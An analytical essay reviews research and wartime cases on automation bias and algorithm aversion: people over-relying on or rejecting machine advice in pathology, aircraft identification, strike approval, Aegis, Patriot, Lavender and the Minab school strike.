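The weight a person gives to advice ranges from 0, if they ignore it, to 1, if they adopt it completely. If a staff officer thinks there are 200 enemy vehicles in a valley, the machine estimates 400, and the officer settles on 300, the weight is 0.5. Averaging the two estimates is sensible if they are independent and equally good, but people usually move only about 30 percent of the way towards advice.

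In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied anchoring in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a real detection model that did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Its estimate influenced the experts' second answers almost as much as their own earlier estimates did.

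A partial move like this can reverse a decision. One genetic test needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells. An expert who correctly estimates 20 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 40 and settles on 30 would then accept a sample they had been right to reject. In about 7 percent of all estimates made with AI, an expert moved from the correct side of the 25 percent threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. Some of these reversals might have happened anyway, because experts vary in how they judge such images, and no group repeated the task without AI for comparison. Experts relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been more confident in their unaided estimates.

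Anchoring on a plan is harder to measure, but an incident at the US Army War College looks like an example. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe a wargame that officers on a course for theatre army staffs played on 18 July 2025. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked Donovan for a solution. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this after thirty minutes, yet one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team's deference delayed necessary changes and nearly made it lose the game.

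This evidence is anecdotal, as Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge. The remark came from one player, and staffs without any software also cling to their first plan. Even so, the player appealed to the machine *after* the team had found the flaw, when more information would not have helped. The player was using the machine's approval as a reason to discount what the team already knew. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might have accounted for the resource limits, but a team that had watched it get most things right would have had better grounds for deferring to it.

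### Less time to check

When time is short, checking one recommendation leaves less time for the next. This should make people rely on the machine more, but researchers disagree about how consistently it does. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a way to measure reliance on AI tools, calls the evidence for this effect robust and cites seven studies. Rosbach and colleagues, whose earlier work is one of the seven, call the findings mixed and point to an experiment in which people relied on automation less under time pressure. This may be because reading advice also takes time, so hurried operators skip it.

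The pathology experiment suggests how both could be right. The experts had a time limit for half of the images. Under time pressure they relied more on the AI, but they didn't switch from a correct judgement to a wrong one any more often. When they did switch, their estimates were further from the truth. A headquarters that counted only wrong decisions would have seen no effect of time pressure.

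Rare and ambiguous cases also make over-reliance worse, according to research summarised in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a review published in September 2026. Hidden launchers are both rare and ambiguous, and a force would most want a person to examine them. A common proposal is to let the machine settle the easy cases and pass the doubtful ones to a human. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a similar arrangement by showing people the AI's two most likely answers on 122 questions where it had low confidence. This raised people's accuracy from 44 to 61 percent when the AI's first choice was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy went from 19 to 25 percent, a change small enough to be chance, and they adopted wrong AI answers more often than not. People working alone also did badly on these questions, so they had little basis for overruling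 the machine.

People who stop checking a machine's advice may feel no less sure of their answers. The September review describes an experiment in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. A commander may therefore learn very little by asking an analyst whether they are sure.

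### Knowledge of AI and willingness to follow it

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked whether people who know more about AI use its advice differently. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In Russia and China they sampled only city dwellers.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They had five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After answering, participants usually received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst",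 which had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The experiment randomised all of this, including whether the advice was right. In some rounds participants received no advice, and their first answer stood.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI on three measures: a short quiz, how much they had heard or read about AI, and whether they had programmed or used AI products. They then estimated how often people at each level changed their answer after advice from the AI:

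| Measure of background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

They interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this reading, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot use it about as much as they should.

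But the curve shows how often people changed their answers, and some of those changes were correct, so it measures reliance rather than over-reliance. A fall from 25 to 16 percent could mean that knowledgeable people rejected more bad advice, or that they rejected more advice of every kind. The results for participants who had done poorly during practice support the interpretation better. When the AI's advice led them to change an answer, those with the least background in AI were right about half the time, and those with the most were right nearly 70 percent of the time.

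The right-hand end of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise from no knowledge to some knowledge than for the fall among experts.

Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. Switching more often is reasonable for people who have just learned that they can't tell the aircraft apart.

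### The West Point experiment

Kahn and Horowitz, with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point, gave the same test to cadets in May 2025. They contacted 529 students in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the test for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

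To count errors of over-reliance, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. They reported the results with two different denominators:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which the person switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 | 143 |
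| Those switches as a share of all the rounds above | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted rate of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent understate how easily people were misled, because about half of the rounds they count appear to have had correct advice, which could not mislead anybody. The figures of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public better show what happens when the machine is wrong, because they come from a statistical model that used only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups. The cadets' figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1 percent, but that whole interval is below the public's, which runs from 15.0 to 21.3 percent.

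The cadets also responded to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when it was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5 against 6.1 percent). Neither factor affected the young people in the public sample. The paper's summary statistics show overall switching rates about twice as high as these results imply in both groups, and the paper doesn't explain why, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the rates themselves.

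Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It is a better habit than responding to the word "AI". In this experiment, however, the amount of testing the cadets were told about had no bearing on whether the advice was right, which was randomised. The cadets were trusting a claim they couldn't check. Officers with the same habit would benefit from an honest test report, but they would also be misled by a vendor that exaggerated its testing.

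The study also reports that the cadets rejected *correct* advice in 229 rounds (44.4 percent) and the public in 718 (45.1 percent). Kahn and colleagues conclude that distrust was equally common in both groups and much more common than over-reliance, but the figures can't support that. If about half of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice, 229 rejections would mean they refused nearly nine-tenths of it. The count almost certainly includes people who already had the right answer before the AI agreed with them, and so had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

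### Whether training explains the cadets' advantage

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and its theme for the academic year of the experiment was "The Human and the Machine". Kahn and colleagues suggest that this education, together with military training in general, made the cadets harder to mislead, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI than the public, and they were both more excited by it and more worried about its dangers. They were also less inclined to believe that AI is more accurate than humans.

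The study's model gives little support to the idea that knowledge of AI made cadets less likely to follow wrong advice. Being a cadet lowered the odds of following it by about 60 percent, but once the model accounted for group, neither a person's background in AI nor their general trust in AI had a detectable effect. If lessons about AI were protecting the cadets, people who knew more about AI should also have made fewer of these errors within each group.

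Skill may also explain the gap between the cadets and the public. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the public 52 percent, in a task where guessing would score 50. Practice had no time limit and nothing was hidden, so many people in the public sample either hadn't understood the task or weren't trying. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking the machine's answer, so calling that automation bias seems a stretch. A gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of how well someone understood the task or how hard they were trying.

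Other research shows that capable people can be very hard to mislead. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, quiz teams abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI only 1.7 percent of the time. But the teams that were best at answering questions were not reliably the best at using the AI. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed correct advice 64.5 percent of the time.

The two groups differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had become part of student life. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but less obviously true of the decision to accept an AI's correction. The public sample also came from nine countries, and the statistical model didn't adjust for nationality. A stronger study would test the same cadets before and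 after training, or compare those who had taken the AI courses with those who hadn't.

If the cadets' training explains their results, the results may not apply to most soldiers, who have had less of it. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The participants were also students who were not in combat, and they made one decision at a time in a survey that took about 12 minutes. They had no other work competing for their attention, and they had not spent a month receiving good advice, which might have made checking seem pointless.

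The experiment could not measure errors of omission, such as overlooking an aircraft because the machine failed to mark it. Participants always gave their own answer first, and when no advice came they could not revise it. The medical students missed 78 percent of the unsafe drugs when the alert system failed to flag them, but no comparable figure exists for cadets.

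## Why officers reject sound machine advice

When an officer rejects a correct recommendation to strike a missile launcher, the launcher escapes, and nobody may ever learn that the machine was right. This kind of mistake gets less attention than over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues think this is partly because most current AI errors look plausible, which makes people worry about who will believe them. They also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. But distrust can also lead to action. In their account, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct machine identification when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

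### Mistakes that people have seen

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from forecasting experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). Participants predicted, for example, how well business students would do, based on their application files. They then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's predictions or on a person's. Participants who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

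Some loss of confidence after an error is reasonable. Suppose a classifier has given an officer ten recommendations, nine of them right. If the next is wrong, its record falls from 90 to 82 percent. If it has given 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, one more error lowers its record only to 89 percent. An officer who is right 70 percent of the time without the classifier should keep listening to it in both cases. It is reasonable to treat a machine's error more seriously than a colleague's, because software that misidentifies one truck will probably misidentify every similar truck. But that justifies doubting the machine only about trucks of that kind.

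A machine can be a good partner because it errs on different cases from the officer, but this may also make it look worse than it is. Many of its errors fall on cases the officer finds easy, so they look absurd. Its correct answers on hard cases are less impressive to an officer who can't tell whether they are right.

### Who answers for the strike

An officer who approves a strike has to answer for the deaths and can't share the blame with software as they could with a colleague. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) quotes a senior US officer who wanted accuracy above 95 percent from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable".

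Accountability could also have the opposite effect. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a worry that soldiers who can blame their technology when something goes wrong will take less care to prevent it. The effect probably depends largely on what excuses an investigator would accept. Following the machine is safer for the officer if "the system recommended it" is an acceptable defence, but officers who must justify each strike themselves are safer refusing any advice they can't explain.

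### Hidden reasons and the officer's own answer

A commander can ask a human analyst how they know that a truck is a launcher, but a trained model may output only a label and a score. The problem is greater with plans. An essay in War on the Rocks describes an "AI-command dilemma": the more creative a machine's strategy is, the harder it is for a commander to understand. Advice is most valuable when the officer would otherwise have got the answer wrong, but in those cases the advice will look wrong to the officer.

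Officers know the reasons for their own answers, which makes those answers feel better supported than the machine's. If an analyst is right 70 percent of the time and a machine is right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors and two possible answers, they will disagree in 34 percent of cases, and the machine will be right in 79 percent of those. An analyst who never gives way will be wrong in about four out of five disagreements. But an analyst who believes they are also right 90 percent of the time will think that they and the machine are equally likely to be right whenever they disagree.

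This mistake needn't involve any dislike of machines, since an overconfident analyst would ignore a human adviser as well. The West Point figures on rejected advice can't separate overconfidence from distrust of the machine. To separate them, an experiment has to give people the same kind of advice from a human and from a machine and compare their responses.

### The Israeli targeting experiments

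Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky made that comparison in *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026). They built a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting, including its interface, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

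Participants judged proposed strikes using intelligence from either an AI system or human intelligence officers. Before the experiments, the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left open whether participants would defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer human assessments because of the AI's limitations and doubts about who would be accountable.

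Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers than when it came from a machine, especially when the collateral damage (expected harm to civilians and their property) was high. The experiments showed no evidence of automation bias.

The effect of collateral damage looks like a special reluctance to let machines decide in the deadliest cases. It could also come from a small, constant difference in trust. Let p be the officer's estimate of the chance that the target is real, and count the harm of letting a real target escape as 1. Let c be the expected harm to bystanders, which a strike causes whether or not the target is real, and k the additional harm of hitting the wrong thing. A strike then does less harm than holding fire when:

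p > (c + k) ÷ (1 + k)

Suppose k is 2, and the officer believes a human report with 90 percent confidence and a machine report with 85 percent. The numbers are invented:

| Expected harm to bystanders (c) | Confidence needed to strike | Human report (90%) | Machine report (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.6 | 87% | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.9 | 97% | Refuse | Refuse |

The officer trusts the two sources almost equally, and the small difference in trust changes the decision only in the middle row. One would therefore expect a wider gap at high collateral damage from officers who are slightly less sure of the machine and weigh civilian harm consistently.

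The researchers also tested "explainable AI" features, which show the user some of the basis for a recommendation. A commenter on the Schneier article, citing the paper, described these as three points of source data attached to the scenarios in the second experiment. According to the abstract, these features reduced the aversion and promoted more thoughtful evaluation of the advice. Shereshevsky goes further, writing that more detailed information "eliminated the gap" between the groups. Both descriptions could be accurate if the remaining difference was too small to detect. If the researchers measured the change by comparing the two experiments, other differences between them could also have contributed.

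This result is the best evidence that officers distrust machine advice partly because they can't see the reasons for it. When a human officer reports a target, the reader can assume that somebody looked at the sources and could answer questions about them. That assumption matters less when the sources are on the screen. The experiments provide less evidence about the reaction Dietvorst and colleagues found, because that reaction depends on people having watched the machine fail.

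A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Showing officers the source data helps only if they then accept more sound recommendations without accepting more unsound ones. The system may also select which data to display, and officers can't weigh an intercept it leaves out.

### What a lower approval rate shows

A lower approval rate for the machine shows that participants were more cautious about it. Whether they were too cautious depends on how many of its recommendations deserved approval. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officers approve 70 of 100 strikes proposed by human analysts and 55 of 100 proposed by a machine:

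| Machine's proposals that are sound | What 55 approvals mean |
|---|---|
| 100 | The officers refused 45 sound proposals |
| 55 | The officers may have judged every proposal correctly, or made many errors of both kinds |
| 40 | The officers approved at least 15 unsound proposals |

In the last row, the officers over-rely on the machine even though they trust it less than they trust people. A finding of "no automation bias" in a comparison of human and machine advice means that participants did not favour the machine. They may still have approved too many of its strikes.

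If participants trust a human more than a machine that supplies equally good intelligence, they show a bias, but that bias may be excessive trust in human colleagues. They may also have had reasons from outside the experiment to expect better intelligence from one source than the other.

Approving a strike also reflects more than confidence in the intelligence. According to the same reader's comment, approval was higher among men, political conservatives and participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. Two people who are equally sure that a target is real can disagree about whether destroying it is worth the civilian deaths, and neither answer can be marked as correct.

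### What US officers say they trust

Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed senior officers about what they want from an AI system. Nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges took part in October 2023, according to Lushenko's shorter account for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Each officer read nine descriptions of the Army using a new AI technology in a large war against an equally strong adversary, and rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5 after each one.

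The study was a conjoint experiment, meaning it varied many features of the technology at random and at the same time. The nine features included the technology's purpose, its precision, how much a human controlled it, and how many civilians died. Random variation lets researchers estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the average rating.

Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is neutral:

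| Change in the description | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths rise from 0–2 to the highest level | −0.31 |
| Precision rises from moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| The system becomes fully autonomous instead of sharing control with a human | −0.09 |
| International regulation replaces no regulation | +0.09 |
| The system collects intelligence instead of striking | +0.07 |

Officers trusted full autonomy even less when the technology was used for strikes. They also trusted a manually operated system less than one with shared control, so they didn't want as much human control as possible. Their trust didn't depend on whether China, Russia or an ally had adopted the same technology. There is weak evidence (p < 0.10) that officers who favoured congressional approval for the use of AI tended to trust it more, and Lushenko suggests that such approval may protect commanders from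 blame.

Officers' ratings suggest mild trust in AI, although Lushenko concludes that they are sceptical. For several features, the ratings were around 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 3.6 out of 5. Even fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59. When the number of civilian deaths was highest, the average fell just below neutral, to 0.47.

The officers read descriptions that gave the outcome, including how many civilians had died and how many US soldiers the technology had saved. A commander considering a recommendation doesn't yet know either number, so the ratings mix confidence that a system will work with approval of what it did. It is also unclear how far the ratings apply to advice, because the officers read about a technology based on the ground, in the air or in space, which sounds more like a drone than an adviser. The article presents the survey as evidence about AI in strategic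 decision-making, while the account for the Modern War Institute presents what appears to be the same survey as evidence about partnering with machines on the battlefield.

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

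None of these officers or cadets received a recommendation and decided whether to follow it. People may overrule a system they rated 4 out of 5 when it contradicts them or, at the end of a long shift, approve the whole list from a system they rated 2. In the West Point experiment, people's general trust in AI had no detectable effect on whether they followed wrong advice. *Black Box Warfare* comes closer to measuring behaviour because its participants had to make a decision, though a hypothetical one.

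### Whether the findings contradict each other

The medical students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues often followed wrong alerts. The West Point cadets did so much less often, and treated human and machine advisers almost alike. The Israeli personnel preferred the human source. These results would conflict if people had a fixed level of trust in machines, but the experiments asked for quite different decisions:

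| | Prescribing experiment | West Point experiment | *Black Box Warfare* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose safe drugs for invented patients | Identify an aircraft | Approve or refuse a strike |
| Following a recommendation means | Withholding a drug | Keeping or changing an answer | Attacking, possibly killing civilians |
| Refusing it means | Prescribing despite a warning | Keeping one's own answer | Holding fire |
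| Correct answer | Known | Known | Depends partly on the value placed on civilian lives |

Caution could lead the same person to follow a drug alert but refuse a strike recommendation. A student who obeyed a false alert withheld a safe drug, which looks cautious, whereas an officer who obeys a false strike recommendation kills somebody.

Time pressure would probably also affect these tasks differently. An officer can refuse a strike quickly, at least when nothing is attacking the officer's own force. A student who ignores the alert system has to look up every drug, so accepting its output is faster. If a headquarters required a written reason for every refused target, refusing would take longer and cautious officers might become compliant.

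Participants in all these experiments had little accountability for their decisions, since nobody died or faced an inquiry. The strike scenarios may still have reminded military personnel of the responsibility they would bear in war, but identifying an aircraft in a survey for course credit probably did not have that effect.

An officer can distrust a machine and over-rely on it at the same time, refusing its sound strike proposals while assuming that the unmarked parts of the map are empty. An experiment that shows people only proposed targets can detect the refusals, but not when people overlook targets the machine missed.

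### What a survey leaves out of a long campaign

Lushenko acknowledges that the survey measured trust at one moment and did not reproduce the stresses of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep. Participants in *Black Box Warfare* also knew that somebody would examine their responses. People may take more care over a study scenario than over the fortieth target of a night shift. This is one way the paper's results could be compatible with the disputed press reports of rapid approvals in Gaza.

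Trust also changes with experience, and one notorious error may lead officers to refuse sound advice for months. Their distrust can persist if they never learn which of the recommendations they refused were sound. Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and an officer refuses half at random. The officer will refuse about 45 sound recommendations and 5 unsound ones. If the force assesses only the strikes it carries out, the officer will hear about the machine's 5 or so errors among those strikes but not about the 45 opportunities lost.

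Over a campaign, the number of recommendations may matter more than the share officers accept. Shereshevsky compares a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. Officers who approved every target from the traditional process would order 100 strikes a year, but if they approved only one in ten of the AI system's targets, they would still order about 1,825. Shereshevsky's concern is that armed forces often held back because they lacked the capacity to attack every lawful target, and that software removes this limit even when each officer remains sceptical.

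## Five wartime cases, from 1988 to 2026

The medical students, cadets and Israeli personnel in the experiments knew that nobody would die if they answered wrongly. In the five cases below, military crews and staffs used a machine's output during a war, and people died in four of the cases. The evidence ranges from a warship's recordings to statements from four anonymous sources.

The two oldest cases involve Aegis and Patriot, air-defence systems that can fire without a human order if their crews set them to. These cases are relevant to machine advice because in at least two of the three shootdowns, the software supplied information about an aircraft and a person decided to shoot.

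### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft by radar, queried their transponders and guided missiles to them. The crew thought the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, give the usual short version, in which Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft and the crew reported a descending military one. The Navy's formal investigation, which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led that summer, supports only part of this. The ship's recordings did contradict what the crew reported:

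| | Ship's recordings | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily from take-off | Descending towards the ship |
| Transponder | A code of a type that civil aircraft use | A military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |

But Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter. It supplied an aircraft's position, speed, altitude and transponder replies, and the crew had to work out from these what kind of aircraft it was.

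The military code may have been a real reply from a different aircraft. The airliner had taken off from the airport at Bandar Abbas, which Iran's air force also used. The operator who queried the airliner's transponder seems to have left the query aimed at the airport after the airliner had flown on, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered it.

The ship's displays made the mistake about altitude easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude, so crew members had to read it as a changing number on a small display and work out the trend themselves. Later analysts have suggested another cause. During the encounter, the ship's computers gave the airliner a new track number, and the old number passed to a distant US aircraft that was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have seen the descending aircraft's data instead of the airliner's.

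The crew had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the launch. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the *Stark*, a year earlier. The airliner didn't answer the ship's radio warnings. Fogarty's report described the crew's mistake as "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously bend the evidence to fit what they expect.

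The shootdown is therefore a poor example of distrust, although writers on AI often use it as one. No one on the *Vincennes* appears to have overruled a machine recommendation that the aircraft was civilian. Some of the crew misread or misreported correct data, and the captain acted on what they said. If the stray transponder reply explains the military code, the crew also relied too much on one piece of machine output.

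According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the Navy had trained its crews to put human judgment ahead of the machine. They quote a training manual that warns that transponder equipment may malfunction. But the manual dates from 1991, so it can't show what the 1988 crew had learned. It also instructs crews to assume an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives. A crew following that rule treats the lack of a signal as evidence, much as the medical students did when the alert system failed to flag an unsafe drug.

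This case has the best evidence of the five, because the ship recorded its own data and the Navy published much of its investigation. But the Navy was investigating its own conduct, and the published report left out that the *Vincennes* was in Iranian waters. Admiral William Crowe, the top US military officer in 1988, acknowledged this four years later. The ship's location matters a great deal for who was to blame, but less for how the crew misread the data.

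### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based counterpart to Aegis. In semi-automatic mode, its software identifies and ranks threats, and a person must order each launch. In automatic mode, it fires by itself unless a person stops it.

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In a third incident, usually counted among Patriot's failures in the war, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, which is not evidence of how Patriot's operators used their system.

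The Tornado is the clearer case of people following wrong machine advice. Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path resembled one. According to Britain's board of inquiry, the Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery lacked some of the codes that might have identified it as friendly. The battery's crew had no direct link to their headquarters because their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. They had about a minute to decide, and believed a missile was coming at them.

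The crew made an error of commission, but it is less clear that they over-relied on the machine. As they saw it, they had no second source and a minute to live, so they had little reason to doubt the label. The people who had made the decisions about deployment and software beforehand had more opportunity to prevent the accident.

Nobody seems to have meant to fire at the F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that Patriot radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched. The officer was changing a setting, not acting on a recommendation to shoot, so the usual question of whether a person trusted the machine too much doesn't quite apply.

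Both crews worked in an organisation that favoured relying on the machine. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for decisions. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that critics said the crews' training emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". A researcher they quote argued that a semi-automatic system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

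They also think that Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War led operators to trust it. But Patriot's reputation was better than its record. In 1992 the US General Accounting Office found that only about 9 percent of Patriot's engagements had the strongest kind of evidence that a warhead had been destroyed. If operators in 2003 trusted the system because of its reputation from 1991, they were, like the West Point cadets, relying on a claim about the machine that they could not check.

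The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. The board blamed a series of human and machine failures and judged that the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission. Patriot's designers had expected heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 its crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

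Friendly sorties so outnumbered enemy missiles that even a low error rate was too high. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of the threats on the crews' screens would have been friendly aircraft. Crews who had trained against simulated missile raids would have expected almost every alarm to be real.

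The evidence is good, though weaker than for the *Vincennes*. Two official bodies investigated and agreed that several things went wrong, but the board's full report remains classified. Neither inquiry can show how much the crew's decision to fire on the Tornado was due to trust in the machine rather than to fear and lack of time.

### Gaza from 2023

The dispute over Lavender, Israel's system for scoring people as suspected militants, began with an article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects early in the war. One officer said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before a bombing was authorised, and handled dozens of targets a day. Officers mainly used the time to confirm that the target was a man. *Human oversight won't solve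 AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises the article as reporting that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp".

Checking for a man's voice or name can catch women listed by mistake, since the armed groups have almost no women in their ranks. The check can't distinguish a fighter from a male police officer, a relative with a similar name or a man who had been given a fighter's old phone.

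The 10 percent figure comes from a manual check. According to the article, intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that about 90 percent were connected to Hamas. The army then approved the system for wide use. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them would have had little or no connection to a militant group. But staff could only compare Lavender's output with other intelligence, which might itself be wrong, and the result depended on whom they counted as a militant. One officer said that a broader definition had brought in police and civil defence workers, so the 90 percent could include people whom many outsiders would not consider militants.

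The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition. It also said its rules require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for every strike.

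Much of this reply describes rules, whereas Abraham's sources described what they did. Both accounts could be true if officers treated the required examination as a formality, but they conflict over whether Lavender predicts who is a militant. On that question, the published description of its risk scores fits Abraham's account better.

The Washington Post's later reporting pointed to a different explanation, the level of confidence commanders would accept. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin agree, but the two explanations are compatible. If commanders had decided that 90 percent was good enough, the policy would have required only 20 seconds per name, and an officer who spent an hour on one would have been applying a stricter standard than theirs.

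The kind of error depends on which of them is right. If officers believed that Lavender was almost never wrong, they over-relied on it and made errors of commission. If their superiors knew that one name in ten was wrong and went ahead, then nobody misunderstood the machine, and commanders had accepted some mistaken killings in return for speed. Teaching junior officers about automation bias would not have changed that decision.

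Time pressure alone doesn't explain the 20-second checks. At that pace, an officer could check 60 names a day in 20 minutes. Other work surely took up much of the day, but an officer who thought the checks mattered could have spent several minutes on each.

This evidence comes from the accounts of six officers, not from records of Lavender's use. The journalist considered the officers credible, and their accounts were broadly consistent, but the military disputes them. No one has published logs showing how long reviews took, how many names officers rejected, or how the people killed compared with the people Lavender marked.

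### The school in Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stands on the edge of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. A week later, neither the United States nor Israel had claimed the strike, according to Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026), and an Israeli military spokesperson said the military was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial US military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible (see Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). A UN fact-finding mission later attributed the strike to the United States.

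The school's land had once been part of the Guard's compound, and US databases still listed it that way. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws largely on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that satellite images had for years shown walls between the school and the compound, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. Some US analysts had noticed the change, but nobody had entered it in the main database used for targeting. The Los Angeles Times similarly cited a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not exchange data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

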